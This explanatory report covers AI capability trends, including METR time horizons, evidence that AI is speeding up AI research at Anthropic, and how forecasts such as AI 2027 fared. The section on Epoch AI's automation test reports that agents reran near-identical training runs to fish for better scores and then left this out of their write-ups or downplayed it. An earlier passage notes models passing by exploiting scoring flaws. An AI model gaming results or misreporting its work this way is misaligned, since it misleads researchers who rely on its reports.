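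Within months, models could solve nearly all the tasks in this suite as well. METR's early result for Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When a model solves almost every task, it is no longer possible to estimate from the data the task length at which its success rate falls to half. METR now warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable. The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom, a difference of nearly a year of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

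Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks. Even with the tasks ready, METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, partly because people have to check whether the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In its May update, METR still had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

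In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published a METR update with much longer tasks, and some that require judgement. For one task, models had to design new tests of AI, which METR's staff graded. The staff considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

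Even here, newer models did better. On test design, models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Such grades are hard to turn into a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. As automatically scored tasks become too easy, more of the evidence about frontier models will have to come from slower, less precise tests like these.

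### Success on real work

METR has long cautioned that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can score. Agents' success rates fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead. METR's human times also come from newcomers to a project, who are slower than colleagues who already know it. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

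OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how often agents succeeded on work from the company's researchers. Agents completed 46% of delegated tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. That average covers large differences between types of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at complex programming for inference. On a curve with β equal to 1, an elevenfold difference in task length would produce the same gap. So task length alone isn't enough to predict whether an agent can do a task.

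In September, OpenAI said in its first report under the same title that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These results are compatible with that claim, since an agent may well manage such tasks under human direction and still fail at more than half of the two- to four-hour tasks it attempts alone.

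The speed of improvement is more in line with the benchmarks. A rise from 23% to 46% nearly triples the odds of success. If β is 1, the 50% horizon also nearly tripled, and if the two figures are seven or eight months apart, it doubled about every five months. METR's doubling time since 2023 is just over four months.

Naam is more sceptical, based on tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut problems because a program has to score them, so forecasts that extend them overestimate what AI can do in messy real work. Using ECI scores to extend METR's data, he estimates that the best model had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he matches the models, the gaps shrink to the 33- and 41-fold differences mentioned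 earlier. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

Both sets of OpenAI figures can be right. Agents complete nearly half of tasks that take about three hours, yet they fail one in five that take 12 minutes. Success on real work seems to depend only weakly on task length (β is about 0.6), so the 80% horizon is less than a tenth of the 50% horizon, whereas it would be a quarter if β were 1. The gap between benchmarks and real work is therefore larger when horizons are compared at 80% than at 50%.

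Naam lists three objections. The first is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. It certainly adds error, particularly beyond 16 hours, where METR has no reliable data. But under the formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues, a 33-fold error in the time horizon would require the capability estimate to be off by 0.95 units, nearly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. An error that large seems too implausible to be the main explanation.

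The second objection is that Anthropic, which has published less about its internal work, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain why the gaps for the best model overall are about four times as large as those for matched models, but not the 33-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's models with their own estimated horizons.

The third explanation, that some of the delegated tasks are impossible, is harder to dismiss. Most of METR's tasks have been completed by at least one person, but a researcher may unknowingly ask an agent for something that can't work. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible and β is 1 for the rest. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must complete 94% of the possible ones, which requires odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Its 80% horizon is then a quarter as long, even though its ability hasn't changed, while its 50% horizon falls by 30%.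 If 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon above zero. OpenAI could test this explanation by having its researchers attempt a random sample of the tasks that the agents failed.

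## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Extending a constant growth rate makes sense only while the causes of the growth stay much the same. They would change if AI began to do a large part of AI research. Developers already use their models to write code, run experiments and monitor training runs. If this help brings the next model sooner, and that model helps more than the last one did, the growth rate rises. AI companies call this loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Progress can also speed up for other reasons, so a faster trend alone doesn't show that the loop has started.

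### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data in August 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied the company's benchmark results, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that most information of this kind had previously come from the AI companies themselves.

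METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

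The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers models the company hasn't released. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. If growth in Anthropic's effective compute sped up by the same factor, a tenfold gain would take a little over five months instead of ten.

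That interval comes from one way of analysing the data, and others gave METR estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because AECI scores were too low for Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Hiring may be one factor. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one considered it the biggest factor.

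Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR's guess still deserves some weight, because its staff saw the data and had no financial stake in the answer.

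Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR says it is plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

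Some forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### A trend break, a jump or a feedback loop

The fit to AECI is consistent with quite different histories. Anthropic may have gone through the same one-off break that nostalgebraist saw at OpenAI in 2024, about a year and a half later. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in 2024, and AECI has also risen 90% faster since October 2025. The first break roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, when AI could do little research by itself. If Anthropic merely expanded its reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, its trend would get steeper once and then stay straight.

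The absolute rates fit this account less well. AECI now rises by about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 a year before the break, close to the top ECI score's 14. If points on the two indices are about the same size, which is uncertain, Anthropic was already keeping up with OpenAI's faster pace before October 2025 and has since doubled it. A company that is catching up can outpace the leader for a while, but a Claude model held the top ECI score by June 2026.

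Public scores have shown little acceleration across the industry. On Epoch AI's list, the best score rose from 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 17 points a year. Errors of two or three points in each score could account for the difference between this rate and the baseline of 14. Industry-wide growth can also speed up while each company grows at a steady rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. The combined rate rose because Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year, came to make up a larger share of the total, while OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold.

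Much of the gain may instead have come from a single larger model. Anthropic's Mythos models are a tier above its Opus models, and *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart with a jump in scores when Mythos arrives. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data well. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to allow time for the model to affect research, the ratio is 1.69.

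Outside estimates of training compute make a jump in compute plausible. The estimates cited earlier put Claude Mythos Preview at 6 to 26 times the compute of Claude Opus 4, released less than a year before. At a growth rate of fivefold a year, the increase would have been less than fivefold. However, METR has seen Anthropic's real figures and rules out faster growth in compute as the cause. METR might mean only that compute doesn't explain the change in slope, as dprkay suggests, which would still allow for a jump.

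Data on unreleased models are also evidence against a jump with no change of slope. Mowshowitz considers that explanation defensible for public models alone, but not once METR's data on internal models are included. Adding those data raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The three readings lead to different predictions:

| Reading | Models of the same size | AECI over the next year | Other developers |
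|---|---|---|---|
| One-off break | One change of slope, then a straight line | Keeps rising by about 29 points a year | No second break at OpenAI |
| Jump with a larger model | Little or moderate change of slope | Slows until the next increase in size | Similar jumps when they train larger models |
| AI doing the research | Slope keeps getting steeper | Rises by more than 29 points a year | Speed up once they have equally useful models |

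Comparing models of the same size should help most, but the available data are ambiguous. dprkay finds that the scores of Anthropic's models other than Mythos rise by 34.8 points a year, even faster than the Mythos line. If both rates held, the lines would soon cross, so at least one rate has to change. Part of the Opus gain may be catch-up, because Anthropic can now train Opus models on the outputs of Mythos.

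Anthropic could settle more of this by publishing how much training compute it needs each quarter to reach a fixed capability. Those figures would remove the effect of larger training runs, but they wouldn't show whether people or AI had found the improvements.

For now, public data seem to support a speedup of around 1.5 times at Anthropic better than a full doubling. dprkay similarly guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. A rise in speed during the year would fit a feedback loop, but there are few models to measure it with, and their error bars are large.

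### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works out how much faster in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The first step separates algorithms from compute. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate of effective compute is c + a, where c is the rate for training compute and a is the rate for algorithmic efficiency. Doubling it gives 2(c + a). If c hasn't changed, algorithms have to supply the remaining c + 2a, so algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of

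(c + 2a) / a = 2 + c/a

With compute growing fivefold and efficiency threefold a year, c is 0.70 and a is 0.48 orders of magnitude, so algorithmic progress would have to be 3.5 times as fast to double the overall rate. Effective compute would then grow 225-fold (15²) a year instead of 15-fold. Compute supplies a factor of five, so algorithms would have to improve 45-fold a year instead of threefold.

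Cotra's factor of 2.5 to 3 is correct only if algorithms normally contribute at least as much as compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 5- to 25-fold. That is well above the threefold estimate for pre-training. But AECI measures finished models, so Anson Ho's guess of tenfold for all software improvements is a better match, and it gives a factor of 2.7. Cotra then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

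The second step goes from algorithms to labour. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so working faster doesn't speed up discovery in proportion. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, with labour and experiments equally important:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute keeps to its previous trend, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour. In general, labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' own work, must equal the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 for that speed-up therefore implies a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

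The result changes a lot with the inputs. For a smaller overall speed-up s, the formula for algorithms becomes s + (s − 1) × c/a. The table assumes fivefold growth in compute and treats METR's 80% as a share of the added speed.

| Speed-up caused by AI | Labour uplift if algorithms normally gain 3× a year | Labour uplift if they gain 10× |
|---|---|---|
| 1.32 (80% of the acceleration at 1.4) | 3.2 | 2.4 |
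| 1.72 (80% of the acceleration at 1.9) | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| 2 (a doubling, all from AI) | 12 | 7.3 |

The equal weighting of labour and experiments matters as much. In the bottom right-hand cell, changing the exponent on labour from 0.5 to 0.7 would lower the uplift from 7.3 to 4, and changing it to 0.3 would raise the uplift to 27.

In the third step, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need more and more help to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, they would need an uplift of around tenfold. That would be like every researcher doing ten days of work in a day, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12-fold, but people can easily overestimate how much a new tool helps them, and a faster individual may still have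 to wait for colleagues or chips.

### When the loop grows and when it fades

Economists who study growth often model research with an equation associated with Charles Jones. In a version for AI, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A is

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × K^κ × A^−β

where L is research labour, K is compute for experiments and θ is a constant. The exponents λ and κ measure how much extra labour and extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cotra's square rule corresponds to λ = κ = 0.5.

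Now suppose AI supplies the labour, so that better algorithms mean more of it. If a 1% rise in A adds ε% to L, then L is proportional to A^ε. With experiment compute fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(ελ − β). It rises over time if

ελ > β

and falls if ελ is smaller than β. Once AI does all the research, a twofold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Then ε is 1 and the condition becomes λ/β > 1. The ratio λ/β is often called the returns to research effort.

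Past data give a rough idea of this ratio. If algorithms improved at a steady rate before AI helped much, growth in labour and experiments must have just offset the rising difficulty of ideas. If λ also equals κ, the condition is that algorithms improved by a larger factor each year than the growth factors for researchers and experiment compute multiplied together. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. If it grows 1.7-fold and experiment compute grows fivefold, the product is 8.5.

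A threefold annual gain in efficiency is well below the 8.5-fold threshold and puts λ/β at about 0.5, so the feedback loop would fade. A tenfold gain is just above the threshold, with λ/β at about 1.1, so the loop would not fade. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress alone therefore allows either outcome.

Even a loop that can't sustain itself speeds up progress if companies keep adding people and chips. In this model, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually settles at its old value divided by 1 − ελ/β. If ελ/β is 0.5, algorithms end up improving twice as fast as before. A doubling of the rate observed over one year is therefore consistent with either a runaway loop or a permanent but limited gain.

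Under the same equation, the labour uplift needed to sustain an acceleration grows quickly. With tenfold algorithmic progress as the baseline, a doubling of the pace caused by AI alone needs an uplift of 7 at the start, 18 after three months, 45 after six months and more than 250 after a year. Nobody at Anthropic reports anything like that, so either the difficulty of finding ideas is rising more slowly than these inputs imply, or AI has caused a doubling for only a few months. A speed-up of 1.32 would need an uplift of 2.4 at first and about 8 after a year, which is much easier to reconcile with what staff report.

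Limited compute could stop the loop sooner. A Cobb-Douglas function assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing experiments, though at a worsening rate. But if every idea needs a certain amount of compute to test, researchers who already have more ideas than they can test gain nothing from further ideas. Methods that show their value only in large training runs make the compute limit more severe. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't tell how METR handled the possibility of a compute limit.

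### Evidence from code, trials and agent use

Direct measures of researchers' output suggest a substantial uplift, but probably less than tenfold. In the best-known measure, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

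Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold increase in code nevertheless implies an uplift of more than two, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If coding and other work each took half of a researcher's time and combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa also considers the case where other work is a strict bottleneck, so that every result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thinking. Even instant coding could then only double the number of results, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. They write eight times as much, so the bottleneck can't be that strict unless much of the code is of little value. One reader of Kwa's note thinks much of it may be. In the reader's experience, teams now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as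 before.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and METR (2026) says code output is difficult to map to research productivity. If the uplift was 2.8, reversing Cotra's calculation gives an overall speed-up of 1.3 with threefold algorithmic progress and 1.4 with tenfold. Both are well below a doubling, but they are estimates for the spring, and Anthropic has had stronger models since.

A randomized trial would avoid some of these problems. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups used AI, so the speed-up over working without it would presumably be larger. But the task was to improve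 a single number, which suits AI well, and it did not include deciding what to study.

OpenAI's September report shows how quickly agent use has grown. At the start of 2026, the median member of its research organization used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median member used over $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and those at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. In November, Udinmwen reported daily bills of up to $23,000.

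Until June, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. These hours don't convert directly into labour uplift, because an agent may finish in an hour what takes a person a day, or spend a day on something that nobody uses. And when each step of a task depends on the last, several agents working in parallel can't replace one researcher who thinks faster.

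The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI cautions that its compute had also grown, so researchers might have run more experiments anyway. Questions in an internal technical support channel declined, and one team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers. These are better signs that agents have removed an obstacle, although fixing research infrastructure is only one part of researchers' work.

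People still make most of the decisions. High-level planning accounts for a minimal fraction of what the agents write, and researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. With a tenfold uplift, a result that once took ten hours of a researcher's time would take one. That is hard to reconcile with agents that, working alone, fail at more than half of two- to four-hour tasks, unless Anthropic's agents are much better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's researchers choose tasks for them more carefully.

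### Research without people

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could entirely replace researchers on one project. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a new post-training method that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong method recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

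Sol recovered 15% of SDPO's gain, while Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol recovered 35%, but its method slowed training, and the 15% figure compares scores after similar amounts of time. Sol's improvement also seems to have come from methods it already knew.

The agents' reports were also misleading. When their methods failed, both models repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted them. A company that relies on such results needs people to check each one, which reduces how much the agents speed up research.

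These models had difficulty carrying out an idea even when they didn't have to invent it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 gave up on it after several failed experiments. Even with the paper's full text, Fable 5 fell short of the original result.

This is a single project, and the agents' failure at it doesn't rule out a large labour uplift. Agents can save people a great deal of time even if people still have to supply the idea and check the results. But the test does suggest that research is still some way from full automation, where ε equals 1. In the model above, a smaller ε means the loop needs better returns to research effort to keep growing. With ε at 0.5, for example, λ/β would have to exceed 2, about twice what even tenfold algorithmic progress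 implies.

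## What forecasters predicted and how it turned out

Forecasters have published dated, numerical predictions about AI since at least 2020, and many can now be compared with what happened. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes some of the most specific predictions. Its scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as AI takes over its programming and then its research during 2027.

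That was the authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive, were somewhat later, so from the start they expected events to run a little behind the scenario.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked their own numbers and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They gave each prediction a multiplier, where 1 means that events kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. The idea amounts to

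multiplier = time to reach a level in the scenario / time to reach it in reality

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that value in October. The rise took six months instead of two, so it happened at about a third of the predicted pace.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
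|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

AI 2027's overall grade for its 2025 predictions depends on the averaging method. According to its footnotes, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which gave 58–66%. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

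Some of the individual grades are also debatable. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the scenario's published curve, which contained an error. The lowest grade was for AI's speed-up of software research, which the newsletter Second Thoughts put at 17% of the predicted level. The authors explain that they had overestimated this speed-up at the scenario's starting point.

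In July 2026 they raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August to 70–90%. The August version left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench, which may explain part of the rise.

A multiplier also gives a new date for the scenario's takeoff, the period in which AI automates its own development. In the scenario, takeoff starts at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and takeoff starts at the end of 2027. At 75%, they become 28, and it starts in August 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the 65% date should be even later, around mid-2028, because they expected growth in compute and hiring to slow. This method stretches the whole scenario, including the steep acceleration in its last year, but the grades for 2025 are weak evidence about the scenario's last year because they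 come from a period of fairly ordinary growth.

### The same group's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, which maintains a mathematical model of AI progress, moved its forecast dates later during 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a major revision in December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the new model includes less help from AI before that point.

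In 2026 the forecast dates moved back. The table gives median dates for the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mostly to METR's newer task set and to strong results from new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgement about the capability required, which could not be extrapolated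 from the trend.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described the August shift as slight. It was small compared with their uncertainty, since Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030 and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

That update introduced a simple method based on coding uplift U, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that U − 1 doubles at a constant rate:

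months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((U at automation − 1) / (U now − 1))

Kokotajlo guessed an uplift of 2 now and 20 at automation, with a doubling time of five months. Those guesses put automation 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, away, in May 2028. Using an uplift of 1.2 now, the upper figure from a METR study that probably underestimated uplift, moves the date to May 2029. Using a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, moves it to November 2027.

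Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because this method gave similar answers to one based on revenue and another based on time horizons. But he guessed the inputs to all three, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes in its footnotes that the authors may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland's habit of adding time for unknown mistakes has a better record. The model behind *AI 2027* gave him December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone. He chose 2030 instead, and in August he still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

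### The November revision

Less than three months later, the group calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its previous rate. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's.

According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, the pace in a reconstruction of the *AI 2027* scenario reaches 1.7 only around April 2027, five months later. AI's help with research had received the scenario's worst grade in February but was ahead of schedule in November. This swing is probably due as much to how poorly anyone can measure this quantity as to how quickly it changed. The 1.7 figure also depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration, which outsiders can't check.

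Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously put even odds on this happening before 2029. The group used several methods:

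| Method | What it extends | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent progress in choosing and interpreting experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing benefit of each extra point, in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of their speed-up, at a constant exponential rate | Mid-2028 |
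| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in which AI improves AI | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | A feedback loop, given a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Only the last two methods let further automation speed up progress. The others extend existing trends, and most of them still give 2027, so the forecast doesn't require that extra acceleration. It assumes the faster progress since late 2025 will last. If Anthropic's trend had a one-off break or jumped with a larger model, a straight line through recent data would give too early a date.

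The earliest date comes from running the group's model many times with different inputs and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate, which discards nearly all of them. But the model gave 4% to something that then seemed to happen, so its structure may be wrong as well as its inputs, and filtering can't fix that. The group looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. Keeping only the runs that also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May gives later dates. The methods also share evidence, since METR's report was the largest single influence on the forecasts.

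Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also argues that much of the revision should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a faster pace.

### A panel that expects 2050

Other forecasters give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert's date for AGI was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, was 2047.

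The panel's milestone is much broader than building an automated AI researcher. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI company could automate its own research years before any product could replace lawyers, accountants and teachers at that price.

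The panel's dates and the AI Futures Project's also rest on different assumptions. The panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, then dated that event assuming it happens. The middle half of the experts' dates ran from 2039 to 2065. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the date with even odds is closer to 2057. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows development down.

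The two groups disagree even after allowing for these differences. The November update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. That standard requires more ability than the panel's, though it has no price limit. The panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance that AI will meet the panel's own definition by 2039. However, the panel answered half a year before METR's report.

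The panel's shorter-term forecasts already look too low. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight would take 1.4 doublings, or six to nine months at METR's usual rates.

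### Forecasts built on compute

Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* forecast AGI in the 2050s by estimating how much effective compute it would need and projecting when that much would be available. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the report's inputs with later measurements. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, but expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's estimate is threefold a year. Overall, the report projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while the later measurements imply 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to about 600-fold and 140,000-fold.

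About three quarters of this error, on a logarithmic scale, came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's data for image classifiers, which show a 1.7-fold gain a year, and then lowered the rate because progress on a narrow test might exaggerate progress towards AGI. Cotra said this was the least researched part of the model. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model gave a median of 2043, which becomes 2030 with Epoch AI's measured rates.

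Byrnes's estimate for the core algorithm alone matches Cotra's rate of 30%. But better data and post-training also improve what models can do, so Cotra's rate was clearly too low for forecasting their capabilities.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* similarly added up orders of magnitude. It assumed that compute and algorithms would each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year. Together that makes about tenfold growth a year, somewhat slower than the 15-fold central estimate. The essay also assumed further gains from "unhobbling", which means turning a raw model into a useful agent. Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027 (essay reproduced by Longterm Wiki). Delisle (2025) checked the essay's numbers after one year and found that they mostly held up.

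Later reviews are more mixed. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard whose author used AI for much of the text, counts three major predictions as on track, one (that open models would fade) as wrong, and four as open or too early to judge. *How did Leopold do?* (March 2026), an evaluation done mostly by Claude, named revenue as the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure was $60 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July, so whether the prediction failed depends on whether Aschenbrenner meant one company or the industry. The claim about AI researchers can't be scored until the end of 2027.

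### Surveys and tournaments

Large surveys give a fairer picture of forecasters in general. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most participants were fairly junior, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The last column gives the actual change as a percentage of the median forecast change, so 100% means the median forecast was exactly right.

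| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
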